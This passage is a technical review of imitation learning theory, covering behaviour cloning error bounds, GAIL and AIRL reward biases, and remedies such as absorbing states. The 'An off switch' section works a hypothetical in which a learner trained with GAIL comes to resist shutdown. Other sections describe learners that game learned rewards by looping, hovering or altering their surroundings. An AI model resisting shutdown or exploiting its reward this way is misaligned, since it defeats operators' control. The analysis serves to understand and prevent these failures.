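Earlier theory of BC describes a problem similar to the road example. Let H be the *horizon*, the number of steps in an episode, and suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) credits Ross and Bagnell with the 2010 result that the policy can lose up to the order of εH² in total reward.

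*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon, using a learner that never recovers from an error. It makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), then loses the reward from all H − t + 1 remaining steps. If ε is 0.001 and the reward is 1 per step, the expected loss is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss because there are twice as many chances to make an error and about twice as much reward to lose each time. A learner that recovered after one bad step would lose only about 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

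*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* gives a discounted version, in which 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon. If BC's average KL error on the expert's states is ε, the loss is at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ)². If GAIL reduces the divergence between occupancy measures to ε, the loss is at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ). Increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the BC bound by 100 and the GAIL bound by 10.

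This comparison overstates GAIL's advantage, because ε measures action error in the bound for copying actions but occupancy mismatch in GAIL's bound. A small action error can produce a large occupancy mismatch, as in the parcel robot example, so GAIL's ε is harder to reduce to the same value. The linear bound follows almost directly from the definition of occupancy, because two policies that visit nearly the same state-action pairs collect nearly the same reward. The paper doesn't claim that GAIL is better overall.

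These bounds are also of little use when there are only a few demonstrations, which is where adversarial methods do best. With S states and N demonstrations, the standard worst-case bounds are on the order of SH²/N for BC and H√(S/N) for adversarial methods. When N is smaller than S, both exceed H, the largest possible loss.

### How later steps correct earlier ones

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, tried to explain that gap between theory and practice. They studied TV-AIL, a method closely related to GAIL. It minimizes the absolute differences between the learner's state-action frequencies and the recorded ones at each time step, summed over the episode. They trained TV-AIL and BC on a single demonstration from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The table gives the expert's score minus the learner's, so a negative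 number means the learner scored higher.

| Horizon | BC | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 571 | −5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

To explain this, they define a class of simplified problems with good states and bad states. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a good state, which can be any of them. Any other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state. The learner can never leave the bad states or earn anything there. A hopping robot that has fallen over is in roughly this situation.

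For these problems, Xu and colleagues prove that TV-AIL's loss is at most on the order of √(S/N) or 1, whichever is smaller, regardless of the horizon. This is because mismatch at later steps determines the right action at earlier ones, even in states missing from the demonstrations, as their two-step example shows.

There are two good states, s₁ and s₂. The episode starts in either with probability one half, and the expert's action also leads to either with probability one half. The learner has two demonstrations. Both start in s₁, then one stays there and the other moves to s₂, so neither shows what to do in s₂ at the first step.

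BC picks between the two actions at random in s₂. It starts there half the time and picks the wrong action in half of those cases, so it loses the reward from both steps with probability 0.25, for an expected loss of 0.5.

For TV-AIL, let β be the probability of taking the expert's action in s₂ at the first step.

- The mismatch at the first step is 1, whatever β is. The demonstrations never start in s₂, so neither action there can match them.
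- The mismatch at the second step is 2 × |0.25(1 + β) − 0.5| + 0.5(1 − β), which simplifies to 1 − β. The last part is the time spent in the bad state, where the expert never goes.

The total is 2 − β, which is lowest at β = 1. TV-AIL therefore always takes the expert's action in s₂, only because of what that action leads to.

The general proof works backwards from the end of the episode in the same way. At each step before the last, the expert's action is among those that minimize the mismatch at that step, and it is the only one that minimizes the mismatch at later steps. The final step has no later mismatch to single out the expert's action, so the remaining loss of up to 1 comes from there. An approximate solution adds more error, but in the paper's simulation this error stayed roughly constant as the horizon grew.

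The result applies to the optimum of the training objective as well as to its updates. With few demonstrations, matching occupancy and copying actions can have different best solutions, and occupancy matching then chooses actions in undemonstrated states by their consequences. In the problems Xu and colleagues study, this recovers the expert's behaviour, because only the expert's action avoids the bad states. Xu and colleagues don't consider bad states that an operator put the system in on purpose. But their proof relies on bad states being permanent and absent from the demonstrations, and a robot that has been permanently switched off can fit that description.

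The advantage disappears when actions don't affect later states. Xu and colleagues construct problems in which the learner stays in its starting state whatever it does. Its state frequencies are then fixed, so the objective splits into H separate one-step problems, and TV-AIL's loss can again grow in proportion to H.

Matching visited states can even do worse than copying actions. Suppose an episode has one step and starts in either of two states with equal probability, but by chance four of ten demonstrations start in s₁ and six in s₂. The learner starts in s₁ half the time, whatever its policy. If it always takes the expert's action, its total mismatch is 0.2. If it takes the wrong action in s₁ one time in five, it takes the right action there in 0.4 of all episodes, exactly as in the demonstrations, but its total mismatch is still 0.2. The two policies therefore score equally under TV-AIL,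 whereas BC would copy the right action in both states.

### Whether copying is enough after all

Foster and colleagues dispute the premise that BC's errors must compound. Their bound on BC's loss, for an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, is

8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward an episode can give, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The horizon doesn't appear. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the loss grows linearly with the horizon, not quadratically.

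The proof compares whole episodes in which the expert and the learner run side by side from the same start. Until they first disagree, they are in the same states, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether we follow the expert's run or the learner's. The loss is at most R times that chance. Minimizing the log loss, the BC loss used throughout here, keeps the chance low at a rate that depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their length. Roughly speaking, this is because a longer demonstration has more steps where a flawed policy's errors can show up.

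This works because the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural networks do. If each time step has its own policy, log|Π| grows with H and the quadratic bound returns. This difference accounts for much of the conflict with the older theory. It also changes how to interpret one of Xu and colleagues' simulations. With 19 good states, 1,000 steps and a single demonstration, BC lost 998.87 of a possible 1,000, while TV-AIL lost 0.71. But their BC learned each time step separately, so at every step it had an example for only one of the 19 states. A single shared policy would almost certainly have had examples for all 19 and copied the expert perfectly. Similarly, in the two-step example, one demonstration does show what to do in s₂, but a step later.

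The Hopper results are harder to dismiss, because a tabular policy for each step isn't practical with continuous states. They also don't contradict Foster and colleagues' bound, because with n = 1 the bound is larger than R and so gives no guarantee.

Foster and colleagues trained BC on a simulated walker and an Atari game. When they scaled total reward to stay constant, BC's loss did not grow noticeably with the horizon. Their walker expert acted deterministically, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues, who found BC failing badly on similar robots, sampled the expert's actions at random and discarded 19 of every 20 steps. Both choices make copying harder. For an expert that acts randomly, Foster and colleagues' bound falls only as 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed again grows as H².

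They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of H/n, even in a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. This limit holds even for learners that can query the expert during training and for learners that know the transition probabilities. Adversarial methods therefore can't beat BC on every problem under these assumptions, though they can still do better on particular kinds, such as Xu and colleagues' problems with good and bad states.

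The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the candidate policies include the expert's. When they don't, some mistakes remain however much data there is, and under one common measure of the shortfall their effect is again multiplied by the horizon. Even when the candidates include the expert's policy, being able to recover from mistakes can matter a lot. In an example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's first move is very complicated, but correcting a wrong first move is easy. BC has to learn the complicated move, while a learner that can ask the expert for help afterwards only has to learn the correction.

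*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies continuous control and gives an intuitive argument that some dependence on the horizon may be unavoidable in general, because fitting the expert's data only guarantees that the learner matches the expert near the expert's trajectories.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers noisy expert feedback and argues for on-policy distillation, which trains a learner on its own outputs using feedback from a teacher. The guarantee for its main algorithm, NAIL, still includes a term that grows with the horizon, H × log|Π|/n. Under an extra condition, a different procedure removes the horizon, but its bound grows with the number of candidate policies instead of the logarithm of that number. Like DAgger, on-policy distillation handles unfamiliar states by getting expert feedback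 in them, so its success would not show that a learner needs a reward for returning to familiar states.

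## Errors in the learned reward: staying on, stopping early and irrelevant cues

In the parcel robot example, being off was a state with its own row in each table, and the discriminator scored it like any other state. Most training code is simpler. It ends the *episode* and starts a new one when a simulated robot falls over, reaches its goal or loses power. The learner's return includes nothing after the episode ends, which has the same effect as a reward of zero at every later step.

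That zero can be better or worse than what the learner would have earned by carrying on. It depends on the formula that turns the discriminator's output into an inner reward. Three are common:

| Inner reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), as in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

With −log(1 − D), the reward at every step is positive, so a longer episode can have a higher total reward even if the behaviour is poor. With log D, the reward at every step is negative, so a shorter episode can have a higher total. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the first effect *survival bias* and the second *termination bias*. The AIRL reward can be positive or negative, so it can produce either bias.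 Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that an untrained learner is easy to distinguish from the expert, so D is low at first and the AIRL reward is mostly negative, which favours ending the episode early.

The derivation of GAIL as occupancy matching avoids this problem because it counts the time after an episode ends. Adding a constant c to every reward raises a policy's return by c times its total occupancy. If time in the off state counts, that total is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the constant does not change which policy is best. If it does not count, policies with longer episodes have a larger total, so a positive constant favors them and a negative one penalizes them. Orsini and colleagues therefore link these formulas to divergences only by assuming that all episodes have the same length.

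### A loop that pays better than the goal

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a problem that has three states. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner can also step back from s₂ to s₁. Suppose it does so once, so that its path is s₁, s₂, s₁, s₂, goal. Let r₁ be the inner reward for moving from s₁ to s₂, and r₂ the inner reward for moving from s₂ to the goal. The expert never steps back, so a well-trained discriminator gives that move a reward of about zero. The two returns are

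- expert's path: r₁ + γr₂
- path with a loop: r₁ + γ × 0 + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂

The expert's path has the higher return only if

r₁ < r₂ × (1 − γ²)/γ.

At γ = 0.99, this means that r₁ must be less than about a fiftieth of r₂.

The best discriminator gives very different rewards. The move from s₁ to s₂ makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so its D is 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the learner's, so its D is 2/3. The rewards are therefore log 2 and log 3, or 0.69 and 1.10, which makes r₁ about 63% of r₂. Kostrikov and colleagues report 0.3 and 0.477, which are the same values in base-10 logarithms. The choice of base makes no difference because only the ratio matters. In natural logarithms, the path with a loop earns 2.44 and the expert's path earns 1.78.

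Further training of the discriminator does not correct this in practice. As the learner loops more, it reaches the goal less often, and the reward for reaching it rises, but not far enough. A learner that loops for ever gets 0.69 on every second step, which at γ = 0.99 makes stepping back from s₂ worth 34.5. With a perfect discriminator, reaching the goal is worth that much only once the learner does it about once in 10¹⁵ visits to s₂. Real code never reaches that point. Jena and colleagues note that implementations usually cap the reward at log(1/ε) to keep training stable. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the cap is 18.4, so looping for ever is the best policy.

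Survival bias depends on the discount factor γ. Jena and colleagues consider an idealized discriminator that gives every expert action the same positive reward and every other action zero. Alternating between an expert action and a non-expert one beats finishing the task whenever γ ≥ 1 − γ², or about 0.618 and above. The values that work well in practice, 0.97 to 0.99, are far above that. At γ = 0 the bias vanishes, because an action gets no credit for the extra steps it makes possible. Survival bias is therefore a long-horizon incentive, in that the update favours an action for its effect on later states. But it comes from the way rewards are counted, and it can arise even when the expert always goes straight to the goal.

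### How much the ending alone can teach

To test how much a learner could achieve from the sign of the reward alone, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every state-action pair, so each step earned 0.69 and the demonstrations played no part. They ran this on Hopper, where an episode ends when the one-legged robot falls, so the policy could earn more only by staying up longer. It reached a score of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and higher than BC's. BC was at a disadvantage because it trained on only every twentieth step of the demonstrations, and Kostrikov and colleagues say that it competes with GAIL when it gets full trajectories.

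The same positive reward fails on tasks where the goal is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a Kuka robot arm at a table with three blocks. In one task the arm had to reach a chosen block in as few frames as possible, and in the other it had to push one block against another. People provided the demonstrations in virtual reality. With 600 demonstrations and a reward of −log(1 − D), the learner failed completely to recover the demonstrated behaviour.

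*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports a milder failure in Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing. GAIL learned to land from some starting conditions, but from others it hovered at the goal. The paper's method weights the reward by an estimate of whether the expert would have been in that situation. This helped, but the reward was still never negative. All the adversarial methods tested switched between landing and partial hovering during training.

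The direction of the bias can even depend on the implementation. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns the three-state loop into two diagnostic tests. In the first, every step is worth +1, so it is best to keep looping until time runs out. In the second, every step is worth −1, so it is best to end the episode at once. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first test and did worse than random on the second, while a third did the reverse. Either test alone would therefore have missed the failure of at least one implementation.

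Orsini and colleagues used ten tasks. In five of them (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and a pen-turning task for a robot hand), episodes can end early and longer episodes go with better behaviour. On those five, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas when the code ignored the time after an episode ended. They conclude that the learning was driven largely by the reward's bias rather than by imitation. When they corrected for the bias, the advantage disappeared. This strengthens the suspicion that GAIL's original lead over BC on Humanoid came partly from its always-positive reward, though these results don't show how much.

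According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for these methods, the decision about when an episode ends contains information about the task. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and MountainCar, a hill-climbing one, a learner can succeed by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. By default, the library therefore blocks GAIL and AIRL from training on tasks whose episodes vary in length. It does not apply this check to BC or DAgger, because they learn from individual steps and cannot exploit when an episode ends.

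### Giving the end its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to put the absorbing state back. When an episode ends, their code adds a transition into an absorbing state and a further transition from that state to itself. It does this for the expert's episodes and the learner's alike. An extra input to the discriminator is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and all the other inputs are 0 there. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert's episodes end, and the final step's return becomes

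r(s_T, a_T) + γr_a + γ²r_a + …,

where r_a is the learned reward for being in the absorbing state. This sum equals r(s_T, a_T) + γr_a/(1 − γ), but computing it directly from that formula turned out to be much less stable than letting the value estimates build up step by step.

In the three-state problem, a learner that matches the expert now gets a reward of 0.69 at every step, and this continues forever after it reaches the goal. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 69.3. Looping once replaces one of those rewards with zero and lowers the total to 68.6, so going straight to the goal is best. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from the same kind of human demonstrations that had not helped it before. The full algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), also reuses old experience, so it needs about a tenth as much practice.

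Other researchers have adopted the correction. *SQIL* (2019), which proposes a different imitation method, applied it to GAIL for a fair comparison and noted that the bias is worse in tasks where episodes end often. But *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the correction turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires the engineer to wrap the environment in extra code. Jena and colleagues add that wrapping the environment isn't always possible, for example when the engineer can access it only through a fixed interface. The correction also leaves the information leak in place. According to the imitation library's documentation, it lets all algorithms exploit the ending equally.

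The demonstrations can create a related mismatch. In two of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, the human demonstrators could stop whenever they considered the job done. The learner could not stop early, and all its episodes lasted exactly 200 steps. The learner may therefore be unable to match how often the demonstrators visited each state, whatever its policy.

### An off switch

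Shutdown also ends an episode, so the same arithmetic applies to it, although none of these experiments involves an operator who wants to switch the system off. The following example illustrates this but is not a published result.

An operator asks a system to shut down. The system can accept and switch off permanently, or continue and run forever without being asked again. The expert accepts 90% of the time, and given enough demonstrations, a learner trained with BC would too. Suppose we instead train the learner using GAIL, with a perfect discriminator, a reward of −log(1 − D), γ = 0.9 and logs that stop at shutdown.

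The request contributes 1 to the occupancy, and running forever afterwards contributes 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The expert's recorded occupancy is therefore 0.9 for accepting, 0.1 for continuing and 0.9 for running, a total of 1.9. A learner that accepts half the time has occupancies of 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5, a total of 5.5. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of pairs from the expert and the learner, so its output depends on each pair's share of the expert's total and of the learner's total.

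| State and action | Expert's share | Learner's share | D | Inner reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request, accept | 47.4% | 9.1% | 0.84 | 1.83 |
| Request, continue | 5.3% | 9.1% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Running | 47.4% | 81.8% | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The discriminator scores all three rows correctly. It gives accepting the highest score because the expert accepts more often than the learner. But accepting earns 1.83 only once, while continuing earns 0.46 at every step, which adds up to 4.57. The update therefore makes the learner accept less often, although it already accepts too rarely.

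As the learner accepts less often, the reward for accepting rises. The two values meet when it accepts about 6% of the time, and training then stops pushing the rate up or down. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, this balance point is so close to zero that the learner would practically never accept. If γ is 0, the balance point is 90%, the same as the expert's rate.

If the logs include the off state and the discriminator scores it, each occupancy totals 10. A learner that accepts half the time earns 1.03 for accepting and for each step spent off, and 0.18 for continuing and for each step spent running. In total, accepting is worth 10.30 and continuing 1.82. The learner therefore accepts more often, until it accepts 90% of the time and the two totals are equal.

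In this example, the resistance to shutdown comes entirely from leaving the off state out of the logs, not from matching occupancy measures. The omission is easy to make because a system that is off generates no data, so someone has to add the missing steps deliberately. The example does not show whether a network trained this way would also avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations.

### Changing the formula instead

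An engineer who can't add absorbing states might instead use a reward formula with no built-in sign. Jena and colleagues propose log D − log(1 − D), the AIRL formula, and call it *neutral* because it can take any value. They assume an idealized discriminator that gives R for each expert action and −R for any other. A learner that follows the expert up to the last step and then alternates between a wrong action and a right one collects −R, +R, −R, .... At any γ below 1, this is worth less than the R it would get for finishing. A learner that ends the episode early with a wrong action also earns less than it would by finishing, because its last reward is −R.

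They tested this on five small grid worlds, with 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. In two of them, an empty room and a pair of rooms with a locked door that needs a key, the episode ends only when the learner reaches the goal. In the other three, the episode can also end in failure. One has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In another, the learner should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In the last, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates over 60 test runs.

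| Inner reward | Empty room | Key and door | Four doors | Red then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log 0.5 at every step | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the positive reward, the learner failed almost everywhere, and episodes ran to the time limit. With a constant penalty and an untrained discriminator, the learner still solved the empty room every time, since reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties.

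DAC scored 0.26 with four doors, about what opening a door at random would give. Its discriminator cannot distinguish between endings, because every input except the indicator is zero in the absorbing state. An orderly shutdown and a crash would also be indistinguishable. If the learner opens the wrong door, only that last action scores badly. At γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.69 for every expert-like step, the discounted return is 68.6 for the wrong door and 69.3 for the right one, a 1% difference that noise could easily hide. However, Jena and colleagues tested their own version of DAC, which learns only from fresh experience, so the original might do better.

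The neutral formula did best, but on the last three tasks it beat log D by two to seven test runs out of 60, with three training runs per method. A bigger limitation is that in all five tasks the learner should end the episode as soon as it properly can. None of them rewards staying alive, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that the same formula led to early endings in tasks that do. Chirra and colleagues saw signs of this in 2025 on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. The AIRL formula did poorly there, and they suggest that mostly negative rewards pushed the learner to end its games early.

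The neutral formula doesn't rule out looping either. *Learning from Guided Play* (2023) describes a simplified block-stacking task with a perfect discriminator that gives +1 for anything the expert does and −1 for anything else. The expert grasps a block, lifts it and finishes with the gripper over a second block. Early in training, the learner often drops the first block and collects penalties, so it learns to avoid touching it. It then moves the empty gripper straight to the place above the second block and stays there, earning +1 at every step because the expert also holds the gripper there. Jena and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the learner cannot keep repeating expert actions without finishing.

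For each formula, we can calculate the acceptance rate at which training stops changing the policy in the off-switch example, again assuming a perfect discriminator, γ = 0.9 and logs that stop at shutdown. The table includes the formula that Chirra and colleagues found by automated search, 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1), where x = log D − log(1 − D).

| Inner reward | Acceptance at balance |
|---|---|
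| −log(1 − D) | 6% |
| Chirra and colleagues' formula | 41% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 90% |
| log D | 99% |

The neutral formula reproduces the expert's rate exactly because its reward is zero when learner and expert match, the same as the reward after the episode ends. This result depends on the discriminator being well matched to the learner. If the discriminator can easily tell the learner's behavior apart from the expert's and assigns all of it a D of 0.1, accepting gives a single reward of −2.20, while continuing gives a total of −22.0. The learner then accepts every time, whatever the expert did.

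Chirra and colleagues' formula stays between 0 and 1, so it reduces survival bias here without removing it. A positive reward may well help in their MinAtar games, since losing usually ends the game. That could explain part of the formula's lead over AIRL, but not over GAIL, whose reward is also never negative. They used fixed-length episodes for the simulated robots, as the imitation library recommends, but not for MinAtar, because performance there dropped significantly when they did. It may have dropped because the learner had been getting information about the task from the episode endings.

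Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe how −log(1 − D) makes training unstable because it rises sharply as D approaches 1, and how a method called CREDO clips large rewards to prevent this. Orsini and colleagues found that clipping helped this formula only slightly. A clipped reward is still never negative, and in the three-state loop the cap stops the goal from ever becoming attractive enough to outweigh looping.

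### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

In the off-switch example, the discriminator classified correctly, and the error came from how its output was used. Discriminators can also rely on the wrong features. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task.

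They argue that the problem gets worse as the learner improves. At first the discriminator can recognize the learner by its clumsy movements. Once the movements look right, any remaining difference has to come from something else, such as the lighting or the position of an object in the background. The reward then has little to do with the task, and performance falls.

In the clearest test, the arm had to lift a red block. Żołna and colleagues then added a blue and a green block that had no role in the task. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks had been at the start of all 100 demonstrations. Adding the extra blocks reduced the score of an improved version of GAIL from about 165 to about 30, out of a maximum of 200. BC's performance hardly changed.

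Two checks support the explanation. The improved GAIL did much better when training episodes started from the same block positions as the demonstrations, so that positions no longer helped to tell the two apart. When Żołna and colleagues gave the discriminator 25 new human demonstrations, it classified them as the learner's work, while its output for the original demonstrations approached 1. GAIL's performance also degraded when the gripper in the demonstrations was a different shade from the learner's, even though the movements required were the same.

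Their remedy, TRAIL, penalizes the discriminator whenever it distinguishes the expert from the learner using only the first ten frames of an episode. Hardly any task behaviour has happened by then, so any difference between those frames is probably irrelevant. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks present. They also restart a training episode once the learner seems to be succeeding, so that the discriminator is trained on fewer successes that it can separate from the expert's only by irrelevant details. They argue that ordinary regularization is not enough, because the discriminator needs the red block's position. The remedy works only if the engineer can supply examples that differ in nothing but irrelevant features, because a classifier cannot otherwise separate relevant differences from irrelevant ones.

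*SeMAIL* (2023) found the same failure with a simulated running cheetah whose demonstrations had different video backgrounds from the learner's runs. The discriminator of an earlier method, V-MAIL, gave the learner's behaviour a near-zero probability of coming from the expert, so the learner got almost no useful reward. SeMAIL separates the cheetah's body from the background before the input reaches the discriminator, whose output stayed near 0.5.

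Unstable rewards are a common problem in robots that learn to move naturally from motion recordings. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) examined the discriminator used in adversarial motion priors by freezing the policy and continuing to train the discriminator. The reward for the same behaviour varied widely. The paper also warns that a perfect discriminator makes policy updates arbitrary, because a reward of log D falls to minus infinity when D is zero.

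An irrelevant cue can cause termination bias. Suppose the discriminator can recognize the learner from an irrelevant background, so that D is 0.01 whatever the learner does. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the learner receives 0.01 per step and gets almost no guidance on how to act. With log D, it receives −4.6 per step, so it does best by ending the episode.

If the learner can control a cue, it can produce the cue without doing the task, as with the gripper that hovers over the second block. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) says that such deceptive rewards are a bigger problem when the learner gets only examples of successful final states, not how the expert reached them. A later section covers how language models can exploit a learned judge in similar ways.

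The learner might also change its surroundings to look more like the demonstrations. Suppose the expert worked in bright light and the learner starts in the dark, where D is 0.1 whatever it does. Turning on the lights would raise D to 0.5. With −log(1 − D) and γ = 0.99, going to the light switch is worthwhile even if it takes 187 steps that earn nothing. BC does not create this incentive. Retraining the discriminator would not remove it, because occupancy matching treats brightness as part of the state, just like the position of the red block, and turning on the lights does bring the learner's states closer to the expert's.

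The learner could not control the gripper colour or the background video, so the experiments with them could not show whether a learner would do this. They do show that a discriminator can make such a cue matter a great deal.

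## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and the reward it recovers

When GAIL succeeds, its learned reward is flat, so it can't be used to train a second agent. An engineer might want a reward that is still useful after training, for instance to train a robot with shorter legs or retrain the same robot for another building. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to provide one.

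A reward recovered by AIRL can train a new agent in an environment the expert never saw, which adds a new case to the question of long-horizon incentives. The reward's inputs determine whether that agent repeats the expert's habits or finds new ways to reach the expert's goals.

### A discriminator with a reward inside it

GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary network that can output any probability. AIRL's discriminator has a fixed form:

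D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)].

Here π(a|s) is the learner's probability of taking the action, which the algorithm computes from the current policy, so classifier training adjusts only f. The loop otherwise differs from GAIL's only in its inner reward, which is log D − log(1 − D).

Since D/(1 − D) equals exp(f)/π, this reward is f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π over the learner's actions is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximizes f plus a bonus for randomness. This makes f a reward in the ordinary sense.

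Suppose the parcel robot's driver takes the long way on nine lobby visits out of ten, while the learner picks each route half the time. If the driver and the learner reach the lobby equally often, the best exp(f) is 0.9 for the long way and 0.1 for the shortcut. D is then 0.64 for the long way and 0.17 for the shortcut, and the inner rewards are 0.59 and −1.61, which push the learner toward the long way. Once the learner also takes the long way nine times in ten, D is 0.5 and the inner reward is zero for both routes. GAIL's discriminator would no longer distinguish the routes at this point, but AIRL's f is still −0.11 for the long way and −2.30 for the shortcut, because exp(f) must equal π for D to be 0.5.

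If the learner and the expert don't visit states equally often, the best f has a second term:

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)).

The second term comes from the mismatch between the states the learner and the expert visit, and vanishes when the learner matches the expert. At the end of training, f therefore describes only the expert's choice of actions.

Fu and colleagues built on GAN-GCL, their name for a 2016 proposal by Finn and colleagues. Its discriminator scores whole trajectories instead of single steps. When Fu and colleagues tested GAN-GCL, it was ineffective on every task except the simplest, a swinging pendulum, because a discriminator trained on trajectories overfits easily.

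### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

AIRL models the expert as taking each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where Q includes the bonus for randomness. Better actions are more likely, but worse ones are still possible. Under this model, each reward leads to exactly one policy, but many rewards lead to the same policy.

One way to build such rewards is *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

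r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a long run, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ from the next. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which the policy can't influence, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Fu and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that this shaping never changes the best policy, and that no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without knowledge of the transition probabilities.

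That guarantee applies to one set of dynamics at a time. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can picture as a hall with a door to a room on each side. The first reward gives +1 for coming back from the left room and −1 for coming back from the right room. The second gives +1 for choosing the left door, −1 for choosing the right door and 0 for coming back. It is a shaped version of the first, with Φ equal to 0 in the hall, 1 in the left room and −1 in the right room. The best policy under both rewards is to keep going left.

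Now a builder swaps the two rooms. An agent trained on the first reward switches to the right door, while an agent trained on the second keeps going left and loses 1 on every trip under the first reward. No amount of watching the expert in the original building could have shown us which reward to carry over.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) point out in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. Setting the potential Φ to −c/(1 − γ) in every state adds c to the reward at each step. Unlike other shaping, adding a constant remains harmless when the dynamics change, provided that every policy keeps receiving it forever.

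### A reward that sees actions: copying by other means

If f can depend on both state and action, training ends with exp(f) = π_E and therefore f = log π_E. In AIRL's model of the expert, log π_E(a|s) equals the *advantage* Q(s,a) − V(s), the amount by which an action's value exceeds the value of the state. When each action leads to one definite next state, the advantage is

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the true reward shaped with Φ = V. It already includes the expert's planning, because each action's immediate score reflects everything that followed from it in the original environment.

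An agent trained on this reward in a new environment, with the same randomness bonus as in AIRL's model, maximizes the discounted sum of log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s). In each state, the average of that quantity over the agent's actions is −KL(π‖π_E), which is at most zero, and equals zero only when the agent copies the expert's probabilities. The highest possible total from every state is therefore zero, whatever the transition probabilities are, and the agent reaches it by following the expert's old policy.

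So even with a γ close to 1, this agent's best solution is the one BC aims at. A perfect copier's expected return is zero from every state, so no state is worth seeking or avoiding. This includes being switched off, even if the code counts nothing after an episode ends.

The result depends on the bonus having the right weight. Suppose we leave the bonus out and the environment has two regions. In the first, the expert always takes the same action, so a perfect copy scores 0 per step. In the second, the expert picks evenly between two actions, so even a perfect copy scores −0.69 per step. At γ = 0.99, entering the second region and staying there forever adds −68.6 to the agent's discounted return. The agent can avoid this by taking an action the expert chooses one time in a thousand, which scores only −6.9. It therefore deviates from the expert to reach states where the expert is predictable.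 This is a long-horizon incentive, and it can arise even if the expert had no such preference.

### A reward that sees only states: the expert's ends

To recover the true reward and leave the planning out, Fu and colleagues split f in two:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The term h takes the place of the shaping function Φ. The reward term g depends only on the current state, so it can reward the agent only for being in a particular room, not for the act of choosing the left door.

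They prove that training to the optimum then gives

- g(s) = r(s) + a constant
- h(s) = V(s) + a constant

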